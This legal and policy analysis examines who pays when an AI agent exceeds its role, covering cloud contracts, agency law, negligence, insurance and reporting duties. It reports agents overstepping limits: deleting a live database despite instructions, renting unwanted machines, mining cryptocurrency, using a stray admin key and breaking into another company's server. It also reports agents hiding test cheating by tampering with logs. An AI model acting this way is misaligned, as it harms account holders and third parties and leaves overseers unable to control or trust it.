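Microsoft has a separate shared responsibility model for AI, with three layers. The platform runs the AI model, the application connects it to data and other software, and the usage layer covers how people use the result. Responsibility for security generally lies with whoever performs the task. That rule is sensible for dividing work between Microsoft and a customer, but it doesn't help much when an agent performs the task, because an agent can't be responsible for anything. An agent's own decisions have no separate entry, and Microsoft's guidance on the usage layer is mostly about human users, who need training and clear policies because they strongly influence what the AI model produces.

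Google Cloud calls its approach "shared fate". It argues that dividing up tasks isn't enough, since most security breaches come from customers' misconfigurations, and it offers ready-made secure configurations, advice and a route to cyber insurance from two partner insurers. A developer that started from one of these configurations might well have given its agent a narrower role. But despite the name, Google doesn't promise to share the customer's losses, and its explanation of shared fate doesn't mention agents.

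AWS has gone into the most detail about agents. In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a blog post from November 2025, it distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. Agency is what an agent can and may do, such as which systems it can change. Autonomy is how freely it can act without human approval. An agent that can delete any database but must get approval each time has high agency and low autonomy.

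AWS uses these properties to sort agents into four scopes. A Scope 1 agent can only read and recommend. In Scope 2, a human approves every change. In Scope 3, a human starts the agent, which then works unsupervised. In Scope 4, the agent starts its own tasks. The programming agent in the four cases belongs in Scope 3. For such agents, AWS recommends limits on how far they can scale up resources, as well as automatic kill switches for "runaway processes".

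This advice is directly relevant to case B. AWS lists decisions that "exceed intended boundaries" among the risks, which is close to what this reference calls acting outside the intended scope. But the matrix sorts agents by how much control they need and doesn't divide that control between AWS and the customer. The organization that deploys the agent has to choose and enforce the limits. In its shorter summary, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS writes that organizations should never let Scope 4 agents act outside their designed purpose. In another post, AWS recommends keeping the limits outside the agent in a "security box" that enforces fixed rules, so the limits don't depend on the agent's judgment.

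The broadest attempt is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. It adds layers for business users and for the model's supplier, and aims for exactly one accountable party per component. Accountability also depends on how independent the agent is. If a human starts every action, the user or the organization is accountable. If a human approves the agent's plans or watches it work, the application's developer is accountable. If the agent runs mostly alone, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of one accountable party per component.

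The framework handles the Replit case quite well. Jason Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing without approval, but it deleted the live database anyway. Under CoSAI's rules, the application's developer has to build the approval step, so Replit would be accountable for an agent that could skip it. Lemkin, as the customer, could do little more than give a written instruction.

Shared responsibility works less well when one company both rents the machines and builds the agent. The user, the application's developer and the supplier of the agent platform may then all be the same company. As the agent becomes more independent, accountability moves only between that company's departments.

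### Case B as a billing dispute

In case B, the developer finds on Monday morning that its agent has rented 40 machines for 62 hours, at a cost of $124,000. The developer has no basis for claiming that AWS failed at one of its security tasks, and the charges are correct. The remaining questions are whether any safeguard would have stopped the spending and whether AWS might forgive some of the charges.

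A budget sounds like a limit, but on the large clouds it is usually an alarm. AWS and Google both let customers set a monthly budget and receive a message when spending passes it, and the machines keep running unless the customer has arranged something more. The alarm is also slow. According to AWS's documentation in 2025, budget figures updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. At 40 machines and $50 an hour each, the agent spends $2,000 an hour:

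12 hours × $2,000 = $24,000

So the agent could spend about $24,000 before AWS's budget tool could send an alert. The alert might then arrive at six on Saturday morning, when the recipient isn't at work. Even a prompt alert helps only if someone acts on it, and when OpenAI's monitoring raised one about its agents in June 2026, the on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

AWS customers could also set up an automatic response for when spending passed the budget, but its 2025 design didn't suit case B. One option blocked a role from starting more machines, but would have left the 40 existing ones running. Another stopped machines that the customer had selected in advance, which couldn't include machines the agent hadn't rented yet. Developers can write their own shutdown program, but if it's too broad, it will also stop the eight machines that are training, and perhaps the company's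 website.

A quota is much more effective because it applies before a machine starts. If the developer's quota had left room for only two more machines, the agent's third order would have failed.

| Safeguard in case B | What happens | Cost of the extra machines |
|---|---|---|
| A spending alert that nobody reads until Monday | The machines run all weekend | $124,000 |
| An alert after 12 hours, and an engineer who acts immediately | The machines stop on Saturday morning | $24,000 |
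| A quota with room for two more machines | Two machines run all weekend | $6,200 |
| Human approval for every new machine | An engineer refuses | $0 |

The safer options also have drawbacks. A low quota can block a real training run, and requiring approval for every machine removes much of the benefit of having an agent that tests its own code. CoSAI includes an example policy of halting an agent within about ten seconds of a safety violation. In case B, a developer could do that only by monitoring the orders directly, because the billing data arrives hours too late.

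The developer can ask for a refund after the money is spent. Cloud providers sometimes cancel charges when a thief has used stolen credentials, most often to mine cryptocurrency. At AWS, support staff have generally decided this case by case, after the customer has deleted the machines the thief started and replaced the exposed keys. The refund is a favor, because the contract makes the customer responsible for those charges.

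In case B, the agent used the credential its developer had issued, so the developer has no intruder to report and no exposed key to replace. A refund for stolen credentials would be hard to justify. The developer has a better chance if it describes the rental as an honest mistake. Providers have sometimes forgiven customers who left expensive machines running by accident, particularly the first time, and a weekend's unwanted rental is similar. But $124,000 is a lot to forgive, and the provider may have turned away other customers who wanted those processors that weekend.

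Whether AWS charges for a request can depend on where it came from. In 2024, a software engineer, Maciej Pocwierz, received a bill of more than $1,300 for an empty AWS storage area, because other people's misconfigured software had sent it nearly 100 million requests in a day. AWS charged for those requests even though it had refused them. It cancelled the bill as an exception and, after Pocwierz published the story, stopped charging customers for refused requests of that kind if they came from outside the customer's own account or organization. That change wouldn't cover the agent's requests in case B, because they came from inside the account and AWS didn't refuse them.

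The distinction is harder to draw when the agent finds a key. If the agent in case C used the administrator's key to rent machines, the logs would look much like those of a theft. The key was exposed, and the agent had no right to use it. AWS could reasonably reply that the "thief" was the customer's own program, running on the customer's machine. No published refund policy seems to cover this situation.

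### When another company supplies the model

Many developers build their agents on a model they didn't train, so the question of responsibility also involves the model's supplier. CoSAI describes the supply of AI models as a "consistent blind spot" of earlier frameworks, and its framework makes the supplier accountable for the model's safety systems and for documenting known weaknesses. Suppliers' business terms divide responsibility differently.

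OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, cover its "dots and related agentic features", meaning products that act for a user. The customer decides what access and instructions to give these products and is responsible for the actions they take "on your behalf". The customer must also provide suitable oversight, set limits and review what the products do. If they buy something, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must raise any error with its bank or payment provider. These terms override OpenAI's main agreement where the two conflict.

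A customer might argue that an agent that mines cryptocurrency for nobody isn't acting on the customer's behalf. These rules also may not cover an agent that a developer builds itself and connects to OpenAI's model. In that case the main business agreement matters more. A May 2025 version, since replaced, made the customer responsible for all activities under its account and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". In case B, the model outputs a command to start a machine, and the developer's software carries it out automatically. That is very likely a "use" of the output even if no person read it.

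Anthropic's standard terms are less direct. Its consumer terms make users responsible for all the "Actions" that Claude takes. Its *Service Specific Terms*, which apply to businesses, have no such clause, but they do disclaim Anthropic's responsibility for the cloud platforms that offer its models, such as Amazon Bedrock. For some models, Anthropic may keep and review a customer's inputs and outputs for safety. It might then have useful evidence of what an agent was doing, but these terms don't commit it to warning the customer.

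To recover its money from the supplier, a customer has to identify a promise the supplier broke. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects and otherwise provided them "as is". Suppliers are unlikely to have documented that their models will never rent an unwanted machine. Suppliers that publish their models' failures may be safer from such claims, because a model that gets around a restriction matches its documentation if its system card reports that it sometimes does so.

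If the customer proves a breach, the terms limit what it can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms cap recovery at the last 12 months' payments and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap* on ConductAtlas, the site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's current agreement also has a 12-month cap, according to a machine-written ConductAtlas summary. A version dated January 1, 2026, which ConductAtlas quotes, lifts OpenAI's cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but an ordinary failure of the model would rarely qualify as either.

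If the account holder in case B pays its supplier $30,000 a year for the model, it could recover at most $30,000 of the $124,000 cloud bill, even if it proved a breach and a court treated the bill as a direct loss. For beta services, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, so the account holder would still bear at least $123,000. The 2025 agreement excluded any liability for OpenAI's beta services. New agent features often start as beta services, so customers may have the least protection when they are still learning how an agent behaves.

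The account holder may also receive a second bill, for the model usage the agent runs up while it works. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI calculated the usage, and a customer had 30 days to dispute an invoice. Fees were generally non-refundable, and according to ConductAtlas' summary they still are.

The account holder can be worse off in case D. If the company whose server the agent entered sued both the cloud provider and the model's supplier, the account holder might have to cover the losses of both. It must indemnify AWS against claims about activity in its account, and under OpenAI's 2025 agreement it had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications it built on OpenAI's services. OpenAI agreed to indemnify the customer mainly against claims that OpenAI's services infringed someone's intellectual property.

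Users of a model that anyone can download usually have even less recourse. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's training machines, was built on Qwen3, which Alibaba released under the Apache 2.0 license. That license disclaims warranties and most liability, and a user who paid nothing has no fees to recover.

Three documents can therefore leave the whole loss in case B with a company that had no part in training the model. Under the AWS agreement, the company owes the bill because the machines ran in its account. Under the shared responsibility model, the overly broad role was its own mistake. Under the supplier's terms, it was responsible for checking the commands before its software ran them. Each document is reasonable enough on its own, because AWS can't know what the agent is for and OpenAI can't see the account's access rules. But the company can't retrain the model,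 and it may have had no way to know that the model tended to do this.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. CoSAI suggests that organizations using the most independent agents should contractually require their suppliers to accept responsibility for decisions that cross from one system to another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms include no such commitment.

### The customer's own agent has no row

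Shared responsibility models cover an outsider who attacks the customer, an employee who makes a mistake and a provider that fails to maintain its own systems. They treat the customer as a single actor, so anything its software does with a valid credential counts as the customer's own action. That was a fair simplification for a payroll program, which does what somebody wrote it to do. But in case B, nobody at the developer wanted the machines, wrote an instruction to rent them or knew about them before Monday.

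The missing row is arguably harmless because the customer should carry the risk. The customer chose to run the agent, profits from it and is the only party that can narrow its role. This argument is strong for case C, where the developer left a key unsecured, and for most of case A.

The case for holding the customer responsible is weaker where someone else controls the safeguard. Only the provider can make billing data arrive sooner or offer a spending cap that stops the machines. The provider also sees every order the moment an agent places it. If an account that normally rents one machine at a time ordered 40, the provider could hold the order until a person confirmed it. The provider might reasonably object that a successful customer could also need 40 machines quickly on its busiest day, and that holding the order could cost that customer far more than a weekend of wasted machine time.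 Only the model's supplier can train the model to stop when it meets a restriction. A row for the customer's own agent in a shared responsibility table would therefore have to assign tasks to the provider and the model's supplier as well as the customer.

It would also have to cover what happens during an incident. Google Cloud concedes that the provider's and the customer's responsibilities for incident management "aren't easily defined". With ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the suspicious traffic, but the training team had to match it to the agent's logs to find the cause. Neither side could have done this alone. If the two had been unrelated companies, the shared responsibility model would have specified who was supposed to maintain the firewall, but not who had to call whom.

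Adding a row still wouldn't establish who pays, because CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to regulation, contracts and company policy. The standard contracts place most of those consequences on the account holder, so a developer that wants to recover its losses needs a claim outside the contracts.

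## Who bears the loss in civil law?

A developer that loses money because of its own agent usually has nobody to sue. The agent can't be a defendant, and the developer's contracts with the cloud provider and any model supplier leave little to recover. An outsider harmed by the agent, however, can sue the developer for negligence. Insurance might cover some of these losses, but coverage under many policies depends on the word "unauthorized", which is no clearer in insurance than in criminal law.

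### When a human agent exceeds their authority

In agency law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agents have *actual authority* to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to them.

Some of that authority is *implied*, because nobody can spell out every step. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who has to send a document by overnight mail. If the principal didn't name a courier, the agent may choose one.

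An agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief comes from something the principal did. If a company makes someone its purchasing manager, that person's orders over $1,000 may bind the company even if it privately told them not to spend more than that.

Suppose a human contractor did what the agent does in case B. The developer asked for an occasional test machine, and the contractor used the developer's credential to rent 40 for a weekend. The contractor had no actual authority to do this, but the provider could reasonably rely on the role the developer had set up, so the developer would probably owe the $124,000.

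The developer could then claim the money back from the contractor, who had a duty to stay within their actual authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent who is allowed to spend $100 but spends $150 owes the $50 difference. If the developer would have accepted a $3,100 charge for running one extra machine all weekend, the contractor would owe the other $120,900.

In some cases the principal owes nothing. For example, a contractor with no access to the developer's account might telephone the provider, claim to speak for the developer and place an order. Because nothing the developer did led the provider to believe the contractor, the order doesn't bind the developer, and the provider has to claim its loss from the contractor.

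### Why the law treats a program as an instrument

A program can't be an agent in this sense, because agency requires two persons and the consent of both. A program can't agree to act for anyone, owe a duty of loyalty or pay for its mistakes. The Restatement therefore treats programs as instruments, and adds that a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other instrument's, even if nobody anticipated it.

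In contract law, the developer is worse off with a program than with a disobedient human agent. The developer can sometimes escape a contract by showing that a human agent lacked authority, and can otherwise try to recover the overspend from the agent. A program is not a second person, so the developer can't argue that it lacked authority and has nobody to recover the $120,900 from.

The same rule may help the developer when outsiders are harmed. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. But a program can't commit a legal wrong, so anyone it harms normally has to prove that the developer was at fault.

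The difference could matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an employee acts outside the scope of employment during an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set. If they had been employees, a court might well have held OpenAI liable without asking how careful it had been.

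### Should agency law apply anyway?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong, such as an agent that has more information than its principal or too much discretion. Kolt doubts, however, that the usual remedies will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret. In case B, the developer can't dock the agent's pay, and the billing data arrives too late for effective monitoring. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

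Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more skeptical of applying agency law directly because AI agents are "fundamentally software". They would use it to identify harms, then prevent many of them through the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests. A quota on rented machines is one example. This is sensible advice before an incident, but it doesn't settle who pays when the developer has set no quota.

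In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai raise a different problem, that an agent may favor the company that supplies it. They imagine a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because its supplier has a deal with the seller. In case B, a cloud provider that also supplied the agent would earn money from every unneeded machine. A human agent who rented the machines in return for a commission would breach the duty of loyalty, but a customer whose software did so would need another legal basis for a claim.

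*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would move more of the loss away from the person who uses an agent. One of its examples is close to case B. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

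Yao compares a user who chose the agent's goal but not its means to a client who hires an independent contractor. Clients are generally not liable for how contractors do their work, so Yao would look to the company that let the agent make large commitments without asking to bear the loss. If the agent pursues an entirely new aim, Yao treats this as a "frolic" and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product.

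To tell the two situations apart, a court would check the agent's logs for a chain of steps from the user's goal to the harmful act. There is such a chain when an agent rents 40 machines to test code, even if that is far too many, but not when it mines cryptocurrency during a programming exercise. Case A would therefore be a frolic.

When one company both develops and uses the agent, both of Yao's routes leave the loss with that company. They could change the result if the account holder bought its agent from someone else, but there are two objections. First, a client can avoid liability for a contractor's work partly because the contractor is a person the victim can sue, and an AI agent isn't. Second, US product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an unwanted cloud bill. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where faulty ship turbines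 had damaged only themselves, the Supreme Court left such losses to contract law.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law divided the risk when slaves, who were not legal persons, did business. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had set aside, the master's liability could be limited to the fund's value.

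A similar rule for AI agents would let a developer give its agent a $5,000 budget and owe the provider no more than that. It would also give the provider a strong reason to stop the machines when the budget ran out. But the provider would have to know about the budget in advance, and US law has no such rule for software.

### When does a machine's order bind its owner?

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law. It confirms that two programs can make a contract even if no person knew about or looked at the order. UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments treat the program as a tool. According to the comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine.

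Case B fits these rules fairly well. When it opened the account, the developer agreed to deal with the provider electronically. Its agent then placed an order, and the provider's software accepted it. The order binds the developer if it is legally attributable to the developer, and under UETA a person's acts include the acts of their tools. The credential on the order is good evidence of whose tool sent it.

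The developer's best argument comes from an example in the comments, where a computer is programmed to order goods "within particular parameters" when stock runs low. An order for 40 machines went beyond anything the developer had in mind. But the provider could see only the role and the quota, and both allowed the order. A court would probably hold the developer to the limits it had actually set, especially since the cloud contract makes the developer responsible for everything in its account.

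The law on mistakes probably doesn't help either. Under certain conditions, UETA lets an individual cancel an order after making an error with someone else's program, but it leaves errors by a company's own program to general contract law. That law sometimes lets a party escape a contract because of its own mistake if the other side had reason to know about it, but not if the party bears the risk of the mistake. A cloud contract normally places that risk on the customer. The provider also can't take back 62 hours of computing.

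The size of the order might still matter. The provider had little reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 40 machines. If the same account had ordered 40,000, the developer could argue more convincingly that the provider should have checked.

Proskauer objects that UETA's idea of intention depends on a machine's programmers and users wanting roughly the same thing, while a supplier might design a shopping agent to favor certain sellers. This objection is weak in case B because the same company built and used the agent. UETA's 1999 comments also cover possible future programs that learn and change their own instructions, with courts left to adapt the definition.

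New York's position is less certain. Its electronic signature law doesn't mention electronic agents. The federal E-SIGN Act does, but it protects contracts made through them only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it doesn't explain when an action is attributable.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has drafted a clearer rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. An unexpected outcome isn't enough by itself to change this, so a developer in case B would need a further argument. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

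None of these rules applies to the mining itself in case A. The agent uses machines the developer has already rented, so there is no new contract to attribute to anyone.

### Negligence towards other people

In case D, the agent enters another company's server. That company can sue the developer for negligence if the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) summarizes existing California law as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. Running an agent that can break into computers plausibly falls under that rule.

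The developer's main defense used to be that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. It may still be true that nobody could predict which server an agent would enter or how. Yao discusses the argument that courts should instead ask whether this class of failure was foreseeable, and agrees that this helps show a duty existed. After the incidents of 2026, a company testing a similar agent would struggle to deny that such agents sometimes leave their test environments. The law firm Alston & Bird was already warning clients in July that the question was when, not whether, an agent would hack someone autonomously.

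Foreseeing a risk doesn't mean that a company has to prevent it at any cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer plans 50 test runs, a break-in would cost its victim $500,000, and a properly sealed test network costs $20,000. These costs are invented. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, 0.004% of runs, the expected harm is

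50 × 0.00004 × $500,000 = $1,000

At the UK AI Security Institute's rate of 21%, it is

50 × 0.21 × $500,000 = $5,250,000

Even if only 1% of the acts the institute counted were break-ins of this size, the expected harm would be $52,500, so the developer should have paid for the sealed network. The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore depend on which test most resembled the developer's own. A developer that tested its agent as the institute did, with internet access and no cyber safeguards, would have trouble relying on the lower rate.

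Turning off a safeguard isn't necessarily careless. OpenAI had to turn off the usual filters to measure the most its models could do. But a developer that does this depends more on its remaining protections, so an agent without filters needs a better sandbox, just as a laboratory needs better containment for a live virus than for a weakened one.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) lists facts that could make a company look more culpable, such as ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and permissions the company knew were excessive. The firm discusses them as evidence of criminal intent, but they would be more useful in a negligence claim, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company intended or knew about the intrusion. Hugging Face could point to the June 27 alert, after which OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run. OpenAI could answer that the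 alert concerned its own systems.

The other company also has to show a kind of loss that negligence law compensates, which often excludes purely financial harm. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims for lost income from businesses near a leaking gas storage site, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. If the agent in case D deletes files, a court might treat that as property damage. If it only copies them, the other company may have spent a great deal on investigators without suffering any damage that negligence law recognizes. The company could reply that the agent attacked it directly, whereas the gas leak harmed the businesses by driving away their customers.

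The CFAA's civil claim wouldn't fill this gap, because it requires the intent discussed earlier and expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

In case C, the people whose records the agent opened could argue that the developer was careless to leave an administrator's key in a readable file. They don't need to explain why the agent used the key. They may find it harder to prove damage if the records never left the developer's account.

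### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". A developer sued over case D therefore can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own.

The final text of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still allows other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The Senate clarified this in September 2025, after business groups had worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

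A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The difference between these defenses can be small, and both may rely on the same logs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) recognized that unpredictable systems make rules based on foreseeability harder to apply, but the law doesn't replace those rules.

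AB 316 may not change many results. The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defense. Its main example of the defense was a Canadian case in which Air Canada described its website's chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812.02.

The law also doesn't create a new claim. It doesn't help a developer harmed by its own agent, because the developer would be both plaintiff and defendant. If another company supplied the agent in case B, the supplier couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could still blame the account holder for granting too broad a role and rely on the liability cap in its contract.

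### Why the EU's product liability rules don't cover the bill

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so an AI agent can be a defective product.

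The directive protects only natural persons, so a company can't use it to claim for its own loss, whether a $124,000 cloud bill or wasted training time. A self-employed programmer who rented the machines in their own name would qualify, but the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes purely financial losses, property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes.

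The directive defines "manufacturer" broadly enough to include a company that develops a product for its own use, so the developer in our four cases could be a defendant. But only a human being with the right kind of loss can be a claimant.

The directive wouldn't have helped with the Replit deletion either, even if it had applied at the time, because the customer used the database for business. It would be more useful if an agent in case D destroyed someone's family photographs on another company's server. The owner of the photographs could sue the agent's manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer couldn't use its terms of service to exclude the claim. The company that ran the server would have to rely on national law.

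The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Does insurance cover an agent with a valid credential?

Companies usually insure against computer intrusions through cyber policies, and against theft and fraud through crime policies. Coverage under both often depends on whether there was unauthorized access or a fraudulent transfer. Insurers wrote most of these terms with outside hackers and dishonest people in mind.

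Courts have sometimes held that computer fraud insurance doesn't cover losses caused by people with valid access. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), a health insurer lost more than $18 million to claims for services patients never received. Its own insurance covered the "fraudulent entry" of data into its computer system. New York's highest court held that the phrase covered entry by hackers, not false information submitted by authorized users.

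The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in *Pestmaster Services v. Travelers* (2016). Pestmaster had authorized a payroll company to withdraw money from its bank account to pay its taxes, but the payroll company kept some of the money. The court held that the computer fraud cover didn't apply to the withdrawals because Pestmaster had authorized them.

These cases work against the developer in case B, whose agent used a valid credential to place an order that its role permitted. An insurer would compare the agent to Pestmaster's payroll company and refuse to pay. The developer couldn't easily claim under its employee-theft cover instead, because crime policies commonly define an employee as a natural person.

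The answer may differ under a broader policy. Some cyber policies cover the use of a computer system "in an unauthorized manner" as well as access by an unauthorized person. Mining on training machines fits that description reasonably well. Courts also usually interpret ambiguous insurance wording in the policyholder's favor, but they interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. The developer could therefore argue, without contradicting itself, that the mining was unauthorized under its policy but authorized under the CFAA.

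The table shows how these two kinds of wording might apply to losses inside the account. Its answers are inferences, because no published decision seems to have applied either wording to an AI agent.

| Case | Cover for access by an unauthorized person | Cover that includes unauthorized use |
|---|---|---|
| A: mining on allotted machines | Probably no | Arguable, if the policy covers lost computing time |
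| B: renting 40 extra machines | Probably no | Arguable, if the policy covers cloud bills |
| C: using a found administrator key | Arguable, since nobody gave the agent the key | Probably yes, for the cost of investigating and notifying customers |

Even if the incident meets the policy's definition, the policy must also cover the type of loss. Some cyber policies pay for higher cloud bills after criminals use a company's account to mine cryptocurrency, but they normally require a security failure. In case B, every security control worked as the developer had configured it. In case A, the cloud bill doesn't rise. A policy that covers lost business income might pay if the mining delayed a product, but such cover often starts only after a waiting period of several hours.

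For case D, the developer needs cover for claims by other people. Many cyber policies include some liability cover if the policyholder's computers spread malicious code or take part in an attack. This fits case D better than cover for intrusions into the policyholder's own systems. The insurer might still refuse to pay if the developer knew about earlier break-ins and didn't disclose them when it bought the policy.

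### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Some insurers have started to expressly exclude AI-related claims. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for several types of management and professional liability insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. If Hugging Face's investors sued its directors over the intrusion, an insurer with this wording could refuse to pay even though the agents belonged to OpenAI.

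Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text or code, so it probably covers an agent built on a language model, which works by producing text, including commands. One version of the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation). A narrower version applies only to personal and advertising injury.

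These general liability exclusions have limited effect on the four cases because general liability policies mainly cover injury to people and damage to physical things, and their standard definition of property already excludes electronic data. The exclusions would matter more if an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient.

Other insurers have done the opposite. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition began offering wording that expressly includes security failures caused by AI. This could help in case C, where the agent used a stray key to get past the limits of its role, but it would help much less in case B, because the agent didn't defeat any security.

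A developer that wants insurance for case B would therefore need a policy that covers unwanted cloud charges whether or not anyone broke in. An insurer would probably ask for a quota and a spending cap before selling one, since an insured customer without limits would have less reason to watch its agents. Those controls would also prevent most of the loss.

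## Does anyone have to be told?

A developer whose agent has misused only the developer's own account usually doesn't have to tell anyone, unless it wants its insurer to pay, in which case it must notify the insurer. Incident reporting laws mostly apply when an event is "unauthorized", seriously harms someone, or both. The harm they require is often far greater than any in the four cases.

### What triggers a duty to report?

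A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. It defines an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" on or through the company's information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This includes systems the company uses but doesn't own, so rented cloud machines count.

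"Unauthorized" is broader in the SEC's disclosure rule than in the CFAA. The SEC explained that an accidental occurrence is unauthorized even if nobody acted maliciously. The mining in case A would probably qualify, because nobody at the developer wanted it and it left fewer processors available for training. But the company has to disclose an incident only if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and $6,200 of lost training time is too little to meet that test at almost any listed company.

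In case D, the attack passes through the developer's systems but endangers the other company's. Under the SEC rule, the other company may therefore have to disclose the attack. The developer would have to disclose it only if the attack also endangered its own systems.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for important sectors, defines an incident as an "event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. It covers cloud providers, and a developer that sells its model as an online service may count as one. Companies must report an incident only if it is significant. For cloud providers, one threshold is a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Another is "suspectedly malicious and unauthorised access" that could cause severe disruption. Case A falls far below the first threshold for any sizeable company.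 In case D, the duty again falls mainly on the victim, and the break-in will look malicious to the victim even if nobody at the developer meant harm.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, and it defines these by harm rather than authorization. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The Act presumes that a model is one of the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty to report began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine companies for breaching it.

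A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, including cyberattacks. Case D could well qualify if the damage is bad enough. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A supplier might rely on that exemption, but its argument is weaker when the model has reached real systems.

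California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. "Unauthorized" here describes people's access to the model, not the model's own actions. Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

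The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It includes conduct that would be theft if a human did it, so there is no need to find a person with a guilty mind. But the mining in case A uses $100 worth of computing an hour, so it would take more than 1,100 years to reach $1 billion.

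The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. This may be the best argument that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident to California. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told the Senate that the agents had cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, but it could still dispute that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

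New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That phrase describes ROME's mining better than any wording in the other laws. Lawmakers later amended the act and largely adopted California's definition.

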